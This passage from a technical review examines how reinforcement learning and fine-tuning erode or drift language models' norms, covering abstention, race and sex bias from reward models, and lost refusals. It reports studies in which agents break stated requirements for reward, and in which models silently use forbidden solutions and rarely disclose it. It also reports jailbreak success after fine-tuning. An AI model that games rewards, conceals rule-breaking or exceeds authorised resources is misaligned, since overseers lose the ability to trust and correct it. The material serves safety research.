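Both models stopped abstaining when it lost them half a point and abstained far more when the credit was high, as erosion predicts. The turning points also roughly match the formula. Before training, Granite was right on 48 per cent of the questions it answered, averaging −0.04 per answer. At a credit of 0, abstaining was slightly better, and Granite abstained on most questions. Qwen was right 71 per cent of the time and averaged 0.41 per answer. A credit of 0.3 was better than answering only on questions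 where Qwen's chance of being right was below 65 per cent, and it went on answering more than half. The test had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little.

In *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained four models on mathematics and code with RLVR and compared 15 aspects of their behaviour before and after, including refusal, truthfulness and bias. Of the 60 combinations of model and measure, 47 stayed within 5 percentage points of their starting value, 10 were uncertain and 3 changed. All three changes were in Llama-3.1-8B, which became better at resisting jailbreaks (prompts disguised to get round refusals) and endorsed fewer stereotypes, but answered more often when it should have abstained on HalluLens, a test that includes questions about things that don't exist. The explanation predicts this pattern, though only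 one of the four models showed it clearly.

The explanation should also apply to other norms that reduce a model's reward. In the simulated workplaces of *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026), an agent earns more reward by breaking a stated requirement than by complying in any way, for example by using resources without authorisation. Training on the task reward alone reinforced the violations. A second group also received a simple penalty for violations. Both groups completed all of 32 new tasks of a different kind, but the agents trained with the penalty completed 89.1 per cent safely, compared with 53.1 per cent for those trained without it.

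Erosion does not explain every loss, because RLVR can also damage norms that its reward does not measure. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) compared models trained to reason by GRPO-style methods with ordinary instruction-tuned models. The reasoning models less often declined questions about events after their training data ended, as erosion would predict. But they also produced more stereotypes, and their toxicity score on provocative prompts was 31 per cent, against 18 for the ordinary models. Even when told to avoid toxic language, they scored 21 per cent against 13. Insults do not increase a reward for correct reasoning, so this looks like drift. Part of the gap may reflect which models received which training, since the paper uses the same baseline average for models trained by reinforcement and by supervised fine-tuning.

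### How a network spreads the effect

A network uses the same parameters for every prompt, so training on one prompt can change its response to another. The formula leaves this out because it treats each prompt separately, and it predicts that a model will stop abstaining only on the problems it trains on. Shi and colleagues' standard training included no deliberately unanswerable problems, just as mathematics training includes no harmful requests, so the formula does not predict the hallucination tax on the test questions.

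*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) isolates this effect in the opposite direction. Che, Yuan and colleagues prove that if each prompt had its own parameter for whether to answer, training with a penalty for errors would lead to Chow's rule as β shrinks, with the model answering the questions on which it is reliable enough and abstaining on the rest.

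They then trained a real network, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on trivia questions. Right answers earned a point, wrong ones lost points and abstentions earned nothing. The training set mixed easy questions, which the model answered well, with enough questions it usually got wrong that answering everything would lose points overall. Within ten training steps, the model had almost stopped answering the easy questions too. On 500 questions outside the training set, its median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 in all three runs. When forced to respond, it was still right 94 to 97 per cent of the time, so training had not removed its ability to answer correctly.

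In a control run, Che and colleagues removed the reward signal from the hard questions and left everything else the same. The median probability of answering the 500 easy questions stayed at 1.000, so the penalties on hard questions had made the model stop answering easy ones.

The KL penalty did not get the model answering again. The reward's effect on the model's choice between answering and abstaining is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability of answering, and so is the KL penalty's pull towards the reference model. This factor falls from 0.25 at *p* = 0.5 to about 0.0001 at *p* = 0.0001. Once the model almost never answers, both effects nearly vanish, so it keeps abstaining. A 7B model in the same experiment collapsed by step 10 and did not recover until after step 6,000.

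Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, found the same kind of spread in a task about judging programs. The answer "correct" always earned a fixed reward, even if the program had a bug. The answer "buggy" earned one only if the model gave an input on which the program failed. In one run, they trained a 3B model on buggy programs alone. It recognised 80 per cent of correct programs as correct before the run and none after 30 steps.

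They also measured how far an update on one kind of prompt moves the model's verdict on another. In a set of logic puzzles, where the two kinds differed in whether a conclusion followed from the facts, an update on one kind moved the verdict on the other about as much as on its own kind. Early in training, the network was adjusting something close to a single general tendency to favour one verdict. This helps explain the loss of abstention on unanswerable questions, since training on solvable problems teaches a model to answer without teaching it to answer only when a problem is solvable.

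### Paying for abstention

If abstention disappears because it earns no reward, the obvious remedy is to reward it. Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) made the most complete attempt in *Abstain-R1*. They first fine-tuned a 3B Qwen2.5 model on about 4,600 examples, some of which showed it how to decline an unanswerable question and explain what was missing. They then trained it with GRPO on a set of questions, about 30 per cent of which were unanswerable. On those, "I don't know" earned 0.3, and a correct account of what was missing earned another 0.7. On answerable questions, a right answer earned 1 and "I don't know" lost 1.

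The trained model abstained on 68.1 per cent of unanswerable questions, up from 9.4 per cent for the original model, and correctly explained the problem in 55.1 per cent of them, up from 0.6 per cent. It also answered 57.2 per cent of the answerable questions correctly, up from 48.8 per cent.

Including unanswerable questions in training lowered accuracy on answerable ones. A version trained without unanswerable questions abstained on only 4.4 per cent of them but got 67.5 per cent of answerable questions right, 10 points more than the full version. It almost never said "I don't know" to an answerable question, while the full version did so 20.4 per cent of the time. These figures suggest that the full version would probably have answered about half of those questions correctly if it had tried. Removing the penalty for needless abstention made the trade-off worse. Abstention on unanswerable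 questions rose to 82.4 per cent, but needless abstention rose to 36.2 per cent and accuracy fell to 46.1 per cent. *KARL* (2026) reports that earlier methods that explicitly reward abstention also reduce false answers but refuse too often and lose accuracy.

Rewarding abstention can also fail if the model hardly ever abstains before training, because there are then few abstentions to reinforce. Jha and colleagues' Granite model initially said "I don't know" to 0.03 per cent of open-ended mathematics problems. With eight samples per problem, only about one group in 400 would include an abstention. After reinforcement learning with a reward of −0.25 for abstaining, the model never abstained. Jha and colleagues attribute this to the lack of examples, though the reward was probably also too low to make abstaining worthwhile on most problems. When they first fine-tuned the model on data in which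 30 per cent of the answers were "I don't know", and then used a reward of −0.5 for abstaining, it abstained on 39 per cent of problems. Wrong answers fell from 54 to 26 per cent and right answers from 46 to 35 per cent.

The same limit can protect a norm. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) argues that GRPO can reinforce only what a model already tends to generate, so earlier safety training filters what it can learn. In the formula, a response with zero probability under the reference model stays at zero, however large its weight. Rare harmful responses from a well-trained chatbot are hard to reinforce for the same reason as the rare abstentions in Jha and colleagues' experiment: the model seldom generates them. But training can still reinforce a harmful response that the model produces occasionally if that response earns reward.

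Setting the right reward is difficult because the break-even point moves as the model improves. In the earlier example, a credit of 0.4 raised abstention to 64 per cent when guesses were right 30 per cent of the time. If training raised their success to 45 per cent, the same credit would produce only about 29 per cent abstention. Bottman and Oblomkov studied this movement in seven combinations of model and task. They used the success rate before training to compare the sure reward for an unchecked answer with the average reward for an attempt that a checker could verify. The model never ended up abandoning attempts in runs where they earned more. Where attempts earned slightly less, a model could still recover if practice raised its success rate soon enough. In nine matched pairs of runs below the break-even point, five models kept making attempts when a checker rewarded the valid ones. None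 did when the reward was random with the same starting average, because random rewards did not train the model to improve.

One of the seven combinations was abstention on grade-school mathematics. The model was right on 70 per cent of the problems it answered, so the break-even penalty for a wrong answer was about 2.3 points. It kept answering at a penalty of about 3, but at about 9 it answered at most 3 per cent of the problems. Under Chow's rule, it would still have answered every problem on which it was more than 90 per cent likely to be right, and given its record, there were probably many of these.

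Rewarding the honest answer too much also did harm in the task about programs. When reporting a bug earned three times as much on average as the guaranteed reward, the share of correct programs that two models called correct fell over 100 steps, from 80 to 45 per cent for one model and from 74 to 52 per cent for the other.

The training algorithm can also change the effect of the penalty a developer has chosen. Standard GRPO divides each score's distance from the group's average by the spread of scores in the group. Che and colleagues point out that when a model abstains in every sample but one, and that one answer is wrong, a larger penalty increases the answer's distance from the average and the spread by the same factor, so the division cancels the increase. A penalty of 9 then has the same effect as a penalty of 1, and the threshold for answering falls from 90 per cent to 50.

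Che and colleagues propose to stop training the model to abstain at all. Their model answers every question and reports its confidence *c*, and earns

α*t* + 1 − (*t* − *c*)²,

where *t* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The last part is the same rule that rewarded honest estimates in the urn game. The developer decides afterwards how much confidence an answer needs before a user sees it. The reward for being right is necessary because without it a model could gain by getting hard questions wrong on purpose. If it is right 30 per cent of the time and honestly says so, the confidence rule earns it 0.79 on average, but if it is always wrong and says so it earns 1. Che and colleagues show that any α above 1 removes this incentive.

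With α set to 2 and the same mix of questions that had led the 1.5B model to stop answering, the share of questions that model was confident enough to answer rose from 47 to about 80 per cent, and its accuracy rose from 43 to 69 per cent. In a single run, the 7B model was confident enough to answer 98 per cent of questions, and its accuracy reached 94 per cent. In both cases, a small added component read the model's confidence from its internal state. Che and colleagues have not tested whether the method works when a model states its confidence in words.

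## Rewarding helpful answers: the rule to ignore race and sex

Unlike an answer key for mathematics, a reward model can give credit for how an answer treats the person who asked, because it has learned people's preferences among whole answers, including their tone and their assumptions about the reader. If it gives higher scores to answers that emphasize a user's race or sex, counterfactual invariance lowers reward, and training may weaken the invariance.

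Demir and colleagues tested this in October 2026. They started with Qwen3-4B-Base, a small Alibaba model not yet trained to act as a chatbot, and fine-tuned it on 10,000 prompts from conversations that mention no people. They then trained it for 1,000 steps with GRPO. The model wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and Skywork, an open reward model, scored them.

The prompts came in matched pairs that differed only in whether they mentioned a Black or a white person, or a woman or a man. One language model made the pairs from public collections of health questions and everyday requests, and another labelled them. Of 2,582 pairs, 1,737 called for the same answer to both versions, such as requests for cooking instructions. Another 379 called for different answers, such as requests for notable female or male film-makers. For the other 466, such as requests for advice before a blind date, either the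 same answer or different answers would be reasonable. The main runs used only the pairs that called for the same answer.

### What the reward model pays for

Before the reinforcement learning, Demir and colleagues scored the same answers under both versions of a prompt. They used only answers that contained no words for race or gender, so any difference in score had to come from the prompt.

| Difference in score for the same answer | White minus Black prompt | Male minus female prompt |
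| --- | --- | --- |
| All answers | +0.243 | +0.236 |
| Answers written for the white or male prompt | +0.331 | +0.379 |
| Answers written for the Black or female prompt | +0.153 | +0.088 |

The table combines two effects. Skywork adds about 0.24 to the score of any answer when the prompt mentions a white or male person. It also gives a bonus to answers that the model wrote for the group in the prompt. This bonus is half the difference between the last two rows, which is about 0.09 for race and 0.15 for gender.

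Only the bonus affects training. Suppose a warm answer scores 5.2 and a plain list 5.0 under the female prompt, while the warm answer scores 5.3 and the list 5.5 under the male prompt. GRPO subtracts each prompt's average, which removes the male prompt's general advantage of 0.3. The warm answer is still 0.1 above average for the woman and 0.1 below for the man, so the model learns to write warmly to women and send lists to men. GRPO then divides by the spread of scores within each prompt, which turns these differences into +1 and −1. In a real group of 16 answers, other differences in quality widen the spread, so the bonus counts for less. But the covariance formula implies that tailored answers still become more common as long as they score higher than other answers to the same prompt. The KL penalty, with a weight of 0.001, was too weak to prevent much of this.

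Other reward models besides Skywork also react to such cues. *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* (2025) introduced a test that adds a sentence such as "I am a woman" to otherwise identical answers, and Demir and colleagues cite it as evidence that reward models change their preferences in response. *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All* (2025) found significant differences between groups in the average scores from all eight leading reward models it examined. GRPO may cancel some of those differences.

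It also found that the best reward models were the fairer ones, but *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) found that the leading models it tested gave higher scores to text that contradicted stereotypes about race and religion, and to text that confirmed stereotypes about gender and profession. These opposite biases can cancel out when averaged, making a reward model look neutral.

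### How the answers changed

Demir and colleagues used two existing tests to measure how much ordinary training on the Skywork score increased bias, limiting both to the groups in their training data. In DiscrimEval, the model answers yes or no on 70 decisions, such as whether to approve a loan, for people who differ only in race and gender. The gap between groups is the difference in the log-odds of a yes. Difference Awareness includes 698 questions on which equal treatment is correct. Ordinary training ended with a larger gap on DiscrimEval and lower accuracy on those questions than any of the four countermeasures they tried.

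They also had three other language models judge free-form answers on whether the advice would stay the same for the other group and whether the answer assumed the same competence, kept a neutral tone and avoided needless comments on race or gender. Ordinary training lowered all four scores. Asked how to help a Black grandmother find a Medicare plan, the trained model recommended "culturally competent" support and a search for a "Black Medicare navigator". For a white grandmother, it gave general advice. That pair of answers scored 47 out of 100, while a pair from the most successful countermeasure scored 95.

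The judges' scores are a rough measure. Each judge saw one answer at a time and had to imagine what the model would have written for the other group. Agreement among the judges was only fair after correcting for chance. But DiscrimEval, which needs no judge, also showed the bias growing.

A third test, BBQ, uses multiple-choice questions to detect stereotypes. The ordinarily trained model was more accurate and less biased on BBQ than the starting model, so this test would not have revealed the problem.

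### Four ways to match the answers

The most direct countermeasure, *response matching*, penalises the model when its probabilities for the next word differ between the two versions of a prompt. This is stricter than the norm itself, since even a harmless change of pronoun counts as a difference. The method did well on the yes-or-no and multiple-choice tests but poorly on free-form answers, where the model inserted short phrases about race or gender and the two answers then diverged. In one pair, which scored 27, the answer for a "female change management executive" listed being a "Gender Expertise & Inclusion Champion" as one of her duties. The man's answer listed ordinary duties and explained why gender doesn't matter.

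The penalty is probably too small to stop such insertions. It averages the divergence over all the words of an answer, and the divergence at any one word cannot exceed 0.69. If the model's predictions under the two prompts differ completely at one word out of 500, the average is 0.0014, and Demir and colleagues gave it a weight of only 0.1. The penalty also compares these predictions after the same preceding text. Once gender has come up in an answer, the model may predict more of the same under both prompts, so the rest of the digression adds little to the penalty.

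*Reward symmetrisation* scores each answer twice. A simple program, τ, swaps words such as "she" and "he" or "Black" and "white", and the training reward becomes

½[*r*(*x*, *y*) + *r*(*x′*, τ(*y*))],

where *x* and *x′* are the two versions of the prompt. An answer that scores well only for its own group loses credit. But an answer with scores of 10 and 2 still averages 6 and beats one that scores 5 under both. This method reduced stereotypes and differences in tone but left whole paragraphs of commentary. When a woman asked about fixed and variable mortgages, the model added a section of "considerations for women", which called fixed rates the safer choice because of women's lower incomes and career breaks. A man who asked the same question got no such section. Demir and colleagues suspect that commentary of this kind scores well under both prompts.

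The other two methods compare average scores. *Reward expectation matching* adds a penalty of ½(μ − μ′)², where μ and μ′ are the average scores of the answers to the two prompts. In training, this changes the reward for an answer to *x* with score *r* by about

−α(μ − μ′)(*r* − μ),

with α set to 0.1. If answers to the white prompt score higher on average, the best of them lose credit and the best answers to the Black prompt gain it.

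This method depends on comparing scores across prompts, which a reward model's training doesn't make reliable. The reward model's loss depends only on score differences between answers to the same prompt, so adding a constant to every score under one prompt leaves the loss unchanged. Skywork's general bonus of 0.24 for white prompts is such a constant. If the model gave Black and white users identical answers, the method would measure a gap and start making the answers different. The effect would be small, since an answer one point above average would lose only 0.024. The answers can also be very different even when their average scores are equal. In practice, the model still changed its advice and added talk of identity or diversity for one group, and its gap on DiscrimEval ended far above the starting model's.

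*Transformed reward expectation matching* avoids the problem of scale by scoring the answers it compares under the same prompt. Under the female prompt, for example, it compares answers written for the woman with answers written for the man after τ changes the pronouns. Any constant that Skywork adds for that prompt cancels. The judges gave this method the best scores, and most of its remaining failures were needless disclaimers, such as a note that a chef could be "male or female".

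All four methods slowed the growth of bias, but none prevented it. Even with the last method, answers written for the group in the prompt ended up scoring between 0.41 and 0.97 higher than converted answers written for the other group. Averaged over the two groups in a pair, this difference is the same quantity as the bonus in the table, which was 0.09 for race and 0.15 for gender before training. The comparison isn't exact because the figures from before training cover only answers with no words to swap.

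A squared penalty can't be expected to hold a difference at zero. Suppose each unit of difference between groups raises the reward by *p*, and the penalty is ½α times the squared difference. Training then settles at a difference of *p*/α, which is above zero whenever bias raises the reward. The divergence used in response matching is also flat near zero, so it barely penalizes small differences. Doubling α would halve the difference in this simple case. When Demir and colleagues doubled it in the fourth method, the gap on DiscrimEval shrank, but the general reward, the accuracy on Difference Awareness and the judges' scores also fell.

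Symmetrisation has no squared penalty, and its partial failure helps to separate erosion from drift. Swapping the words twice restores the original text, so an answer to one prompt earns exactly the same reward as its swapped version does under the other prompt. The model therefore gains no reward by treating the groups differently, which makes this run close to the control that a test for erosion requires. Bias still grew, though more slowly than in ordinary training, which suggests that the reward caused part of the growth and drift caused the rest. The control is imperfect because τ doesn't change names or subtler hints, so the reward may still have favoured some unequal answers.

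Results were weaker when training also included pairs that called for different answers. For those pairs, training used the ordinary Skywork score. On pairs that called for equal treatment, the judges still preferred the answers from symmetrisation and the transformed method. But the gap on DiscrimEval grew to the level seen with ordinary training.

Correcting the reward model itself might work better, but only with the right definition of fairness. In *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization*, Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026) train reward models under a limit on differences between groups, and prove that the resulting fairness carries over to a language model trained on the scores. The limit applies to the reward model's average confidence in ranking the answer people preferred above the one they rejected. A reward model that favoured warm answers for women and lists for men with equal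 confidence could satisfy this limit, but it would still teach a language model to treat women and men differently.

### Whether the reward paid for true information

The experiment shows that a reward can reduce invariance, but it provides less evidence about norms like the lender's, which forbid the use of accurate information. Skywork imitates human preferences and does not check facts. The requests were also labeled as ones where race and gender were irrelevant, so if the labels were right, the higher scores rewarded a bias. Some of the tailored answers also contained dubious claims, such as that women in food are twice as likely to find mentors, which was attributed to a "2022 Women in Food Leadership study".

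The erosion formula applies in both cases, but the remedies differ. A more accurate reward model would reduce the pressure on the norm in this experiment, but better data on defaults would not reduce the lender's incentive to use race.

The starting model also makes the result harder to interpret. It treated matched prompts alike, but it was also unhelpful, and nobody had taught it to ignore race, because its fine-tuning had left people out. A model that gives poor, generic answers has few opportunities to treat people differently. *How Does Differential Privacy Affect Social Bias in LLMs?* (2026) found a similar pattern when language models predicted incomes from census records. Without examples in the prompt, the models did no better than chance and showed almost no racial gap. With examples, they were more accurate and a gap appeared.

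The same problem affects a much larger study of hiring. Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, compared ten chatbots with the base models they were built from. Each model chose between pairs of résumés for 177 occupations. The chatbots favoured women and Black candidates and penalised disabled ones. The advantage for women was 396 per cent larger than in the base models, the advantage for Black candidates was 413 per cent larger, and the penalty for disabled candidates was 152 per cent larger.

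However, the base models had barely responded to qualifications either, and the chatbots gave qualifications 235 to 352 per cent more weight. Relative to qualifications, the advantages for women and Black candidates therefore grew by only 10 to 50 per cent, and the disability penalty shrank. Much of the apparent growth in bias came from the chatbots responding more strongly to candidates' attributes in general.

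Greater capability can't explain all of Demir and colleagues' results. All five of their training methods led to similar scores for general helpfulness on prompts that mention no people, but the countermeasures left the model less biased than ordinary training did.

### A closer test of the central question

A cleaner experiment would reward accuracy on a task where the forbidden trait predicts the outcome. Suppose a language model reads loan files that state each applicant's sex, and that 30 per cent of the men and 10 per cent of the women default. Researchers first train it with the sex labels shuffled until it stops improving, so that it starts the experiment estimating defaults well and ignoring sex, with an average estimate of 20 per cent for each sex. They then restore the true labels and reward each estimate with the scoring rule from the urn game.

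Following the norm now lowers the model's reward by an average of 0.01 per applicant. If the default rates were 25 and 15 per cent, it would lower the reward by 0.0025, and if they were equal it would have no effect. The reward should erode the norm fastest in the first case and not at all in the last, so any loss of the norm with equal rates would be drift. The researchers would also have to check that the model still used the rest of each file, since Arnold and colleagues found models that discarded other information about a person along with their identity.

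In the closest existing experiment, the forbidden information is an answer key rather than a person's sex. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025), in *Truthful or Fabricated?*, gave two Llama models algebra problems with a "math book" containing the solutions, and told them not to use the solutions. They sampled ten answers to each problem, scored them with a reward model and trained each language model to prefer the highest-scoring answer to the lowest. To measure how much a model relied on the forbidden solution, they replaced it with the solution to an unrelated problem and recorded how far accuracy fell.

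| Language model and reward model | Drop before training | After ordinary training | After training with disclosure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 8B, smaller reward model | 18 points | 23 points | 22 points |
| Llama 8B, larger reward model | 18 points | 24 points | 19 points |
| Llama 3B, smaller reward model | 8 points | 24 points | 20 points |
| Llama 3B, larger reward model | 8 points | 26 points | 22 points |

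Ordinary training increased reliance on the solution in every case. Without the solution, the 8B model's accuracy on algebra did not improve, staying between 55 and 58 per cent. With the solution, it rose from 75 per cent to 78 or 82, depending on the reward model, so almost all the improvement came from information the model was supposed to ignore. The model's explanations mentioned the solutions only about 4 per cent of the time. The reward models gave lower scores to answers that disclosed using the solutions, but they could not detect undisclosed use.

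The last column comes from runs in which Ferreira and colleagues showed the reward model when an answer had silently used the solution. If an answer was right with the solution and wrong without it, they added a sentence admitting the violation before the reward model scored it. This changed the reward for breaking the rule but kept the problems the same, as a test for erosion requires. Reliance on the solution grew less in all four cases, though with only 254 test problems the smaller differences are uncertain. Some of the remaining growth may also be erosion, because correct answers scored higher than wrong ones even when they included the admission.

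This is better evidence about useful information than the experiment with Skywork, but the models were already breaking the rule before training. The rule was also an instruction in the prompt, so the result is little evidence of how well a habit learned in earlier training would survive. Ferreira and colleagues also tested a moral norm, asking the models to choose "he" or "she" for sentences about workers such as a toolmaker without relying on stereotypes. Naming the occupation raised the 8B model's rate of stereotyped answers by 5 points before training and by 8 or 18 points afterwards. But the sentences didn't reveal anyone's gender, so the reward favoured a stereotype over a neutral choice when there was no fact to check.

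Neither test varied how much violating the norm increased the reward, as the loan experiment would. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) offers a method for this. It takes preferences between hiring recommendations and changes those that go against gender stereotypes, with a probability that rises from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2. Reward models trained on each version then select the answers used to fine-tune a language model. Varying how well the forbidden information predicts real outcomes, instead of how many preferences are changed, would show whether a norm weakens faster when that information is more useful.

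## Ordinary fine-tuning and the loss of refusals

Fine-tuning can weaken a norm even when the new data never tests it. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned two chatbots, Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, on harmless public datasets such as Alpaca and Dolly, which pair everyday instructions with answers. They then gave the models 330 harmful requests from 11 categories that Meta and OpenAI prohibit, and used GPT-4 to rate the responses. Both models complied with harmful requests more often than before, though less often than after training on openly harmful examples.

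Qi and colleagues suggested two causes for the loss of refusals. The models might have forgotten their safety training, which would be drift, or the new data might have favoured helpfulness over harmlessness, which would be erosion.

Ordinary supervised fine-tuning puts little pressure on a model's refusals. It scores the model only on the example answers, and none of them involves a harmful request, so refusing to explain how to make a poison doesn't raise the loss. A general reluctance to answer could raise it, but only if it also led the model to refuse harmless requests. Suppose the model answers a harmless request with probability *p* = σ(*s*), where a higher *s* means less reluctance. The choice to answer then adds −log *p* to the loss, and the slope of this term with respect to *s* is −(1 − *p*). The slope is −0.5 if the model refuses half of such requests, but only −0.001 if it refuses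 one in a thousand. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Offset Learning*, found that ordinary harmless data did comparatively modest damage, and that models lost far more of their refusals when training rewarded them for answering requests they had refused.

Most instruction datasets contain few requests that a chatbot would refuse, so refusing harmful requests should barely reduce a model's accuracy on this data. The erosion formula therefore predicts almost no loss of refusals from fine-tuning on these datasets, but researchers keep finding a loss.

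### How training can reach the refusals

The size of language models makes the loss of refusals harder to explain. If refusals depend on only a few directions in parameter space, an update in a random direction should barely move the parameters along them. In a model with *n* parameters, *d* sensitive directions account for an average of *d*/*n* of the update's squared length. For 100 sensitive directions and 1.7 billion parameters, that is one part in 17 million.

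Springer and colleagues explain the loss of refusals by the path that training takes, which isn't random. Their explanation depends on three conditions. First, refusals must depend on a few directions in which small movements greatly change the model's answers. Second, the gradient of the new task must initially have almost no component along those directions, so that the early updates look safe. Third, the curvature of the new task's loss must turn later updates towards those directions.

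After training for a short time *t*, the parameters have moved by about

−*t***g** + ½*t*²**Hg**,

where **g** is the gradient of the new task's loss at the start and **H** is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes as the model moves. If **g** has no component along the sensitive directions, the first term does no damage. The second term can still have such a component, so movement along the sensitive directions grows with *t*². Damage to refusals grows with the square of that movement, and therefore with *t*⁴.

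Two parameters are enough to show this. Let *u* be an ordinary parameter and *v* a sensitive one, both starting at zero, and let the new task's loss be −*u* − 0.2*uv*. The slope with respect to *v* is −0.2*u*, which is zero at the start, so the first step changes only *u*. As *u* grows, *v* begins to rise too, and after time *t* it is about 0.1*t*². If the damage is 50*v*², it comes to 0.5*t*⁴:

| Training time | Sensitive parameter | Damage |
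| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.00005 |
| 0.2 | 0.004 | 0.0008 |
| 0.4 | 0.016 | 0.013 |
| 0.8 | 0.064 | 0.205 |

Each doubling of training time multiplies the damage by 16. A developer who tested the model early would see almost nothing wrong, and the later failure would look sudden even though the damage grows smoothly.

Gradient descent raises *v* in this example because doing so lowers the new task's loss. The change is still drift if the task doesn't need *v*. If changing another parameter could lower the loss just as much without affecting refusals, the model could learn the task equally well and keep refusing, so the Lagrange multiplier would be zero. *RefusalGuard* (2026) offers some evidence that this is possible on real tasks. A training method that protects refusals preserved them far better than ordinary fine-tuning did, while remaining competitive on GSM8K, a set of grade-school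 mathematics problems.

Springer and colleagues' proof does not establish their claim that damage is inevitable once their three conditions hold. It uses the quadratic formula for damage, whose error can be as large as the cube of the total movement. Because the ordinary parameters move at a steady rate, that error can grow with *t*³, while the predicted damage grows with *t*⁴. Early in training *t*³ is larger, by a factor of ten at *t* = 0.1, so the error could cancel the predicted damage. The sensitive directions may also turn as the model moves, and an appendix shows that the quartic law then holds only if the turning is weak compared with the pull of the curvature. The theory also treats training as a smooth path, whereas real training takes separate steps on small batches of data.

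### Testing the theory

To test the first condition, Springer and colleagues estimated the Fisher information matrix for two small chatbots from 100 safe answers. A few directions accounted for most of the sensitivity, as the theory requires. They then fine-tuned both models on several datasets, either changing all the weights or using LoRA, a common method that freezes the original weights and trains a small number of added ones. Another model rated the responses to 520 harmful requests on a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 is the most harmful:

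| Fine-tuning data | Qwen3-1.7B, LoRA | Qwen3-1.7B, all weights | Llama-3.2-3B, LoRA | Llama-3.2-3B, all weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries | 2.07 | 2.15 | 1.10 | 1.77 |
| 100 Alpaca examples | 2.68 | 2.92 | 1.31 | 1.76 |
| 100 GSM8K problems | 3.63 | 3.42 | 1.10 | 1.38 |
| 100 harmful examples | 4.55 | 3.98 | 4.89 | 4.51 |

Fine-tuning on a hundred mathematics problems made Qwen much less cautious, but Llama was as cautious as before when trained on the same problems with LoRA. Springer and colleagues write that all fine-tuning increased harmfulness, but two of the twelve runs on harmless data did not.

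Springer and colleagues also computed an overlap score, which measures how far each run moved the weights along the sensitive directions. When training changed all the weights, runs with higher scores generally produced more harmful models, except on one dataset. With LoRA, there was no clear relation between score and harmfulness. The paper presents the score as a way to predict damage before it appears, but calculating it requires the weight changes from a finished run. The score can show where the damage lies, but not that curvature moved the weights there. The quartic law remains untested because they did not track the damage over time or measure the curvature's pull, which would have taken too much computation.

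### Training on the least conflicting examples

Many researchers doubt that early updates avoid affecting refusals. They attribute the loss of refusals to *gradient conflict*, in which some harmless examples produce updates that work directly against safety training. In the notation of the erosion formula, −η∇*L* · ∇*g* is positive for these examples, so lowering their loss also weakens refusals. If these researchers are right, a developer should be able to fine-tune safely by leaving those examples out.

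Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Safety Routing Breaks* with three versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct: the one Meta released, one trained on 256 extra safety examples and one trained on about 10,000. Before fine-tuning, the released version fulfilled 6 per cent of the harmful requests collected by Qi and colleagues (its *attack success rate*), and the other two fulfilled none.

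They then ranked Alpaca examples with two published measures of conflict. The first compares the gradient of each example with the gradient from openly harmful data. They fine-tuned each version on the 100 examples with the least conflict, and compared the result with fine-tuning on 100 random ones:

| Version of the model | Least conflict, first measure | Least conflict, second measure | Random examples |
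| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As released | 52.7% | 66.7% | 76.2% |
| 256 extra safety examples | 54.2% | 61.8% | 83.0% |
| 10,000 extra safety examples | 54.6% | 70.6% | 63.4% |

Examples with more conflict usually did more damage. Choosing the least conflicting examples by the first measure lowered attack success by 9 to 29 points. Choosing them by the second measure lowered it for two versions, but for the third, these examples did more damage than random ones. In every case, the fine-tuned model fulfilled more than half of the harmful requests.

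The experiment by Guo and colleagues is the strongest evidence that harmless fine-tuning removes refusals through drift. Most studies record only that refusals fall, which both erosion and drift predict. Erosion can occur only if the steps that lower the training loss also weaken refusals. Guo and colleagues reduced this tendency while keeping the model, the number of examples and the training settings the same. If erosion had caused the whole loss, most refusals should have survived. Instead, about two-thirds or more of the rise in attack success remained under the first measure. Erosion may not explain even the part that disappeared, because two tasks can conflict merely by using the same parameters, without either gaining from the other's failure.

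The experiment is an imperfect control. Even the least conflicting examples may conflict a little. Guo and colleagues also ranked the examples before training, while the theory of Springer and colleagues allows conflict to develop later. The ranking may also have selected examples of a particular length or subject, and the comparison covers only Llama, with two random seeds. Guo and colleagues say that it rules out conflict as the primary cause, but it doesn't rule out conflict that arises during training. If such conflict comes only from shared parameters, however, the result is still drift.

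### Harsh and gentle training

Other abilities suffered in these experiments too, which also suggests drift. A model that gave up refusals in exchange for a better score would have no reason to get worse at answering examination questions. Guo and colleagues tested the released Llama on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice examination with four options per question:

| Fine-tuning on Alpaca | Attack success rate | MMLU score |
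| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 6% | 69% |
| 100 examples, all weights | 75% | 55% |
| 5,000 examples, all weights | 71% | 28% |
| 100 examples, LoRA | 2% | 68% |
| 5,000 examples, LoRA | 45% | 65% |

After 5,000 examples with all weights changing, the model scored little better on MMLU than the 25 per cent expected from random guessing. Few developers would release a model this damaged, and these settings probably exaggerate the effect of careful fine-tuning. LoRA did no harm with 100 examples but considerable harm with 5,000. But in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, even 5,000 examples with LoRA raised attack success only from 7 to 9 per cent. Other LoRA results also conflict. *RefusalGuard* reports that LoRA training on GSM8K substantially weakened refusals in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, though less than harmful data did, whereas Springer and colleagues found no loss in a smaller Llama trained on 100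 GSM8K problems.

The lost refusals were easy to recover. Ten safety examples brought attack success back to zero after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, and 50 safety examples were enough after fine-tuning on 5,000. Making each answer begin with an apology, with no further training, cut attack success from 60 to 2 per cent in the version with 10,000 extra safety examples, and from 86 to 35 per cent in the version with 256. The fine-tuned models must therefore have kept much of what they needed to recognise a harmful request.

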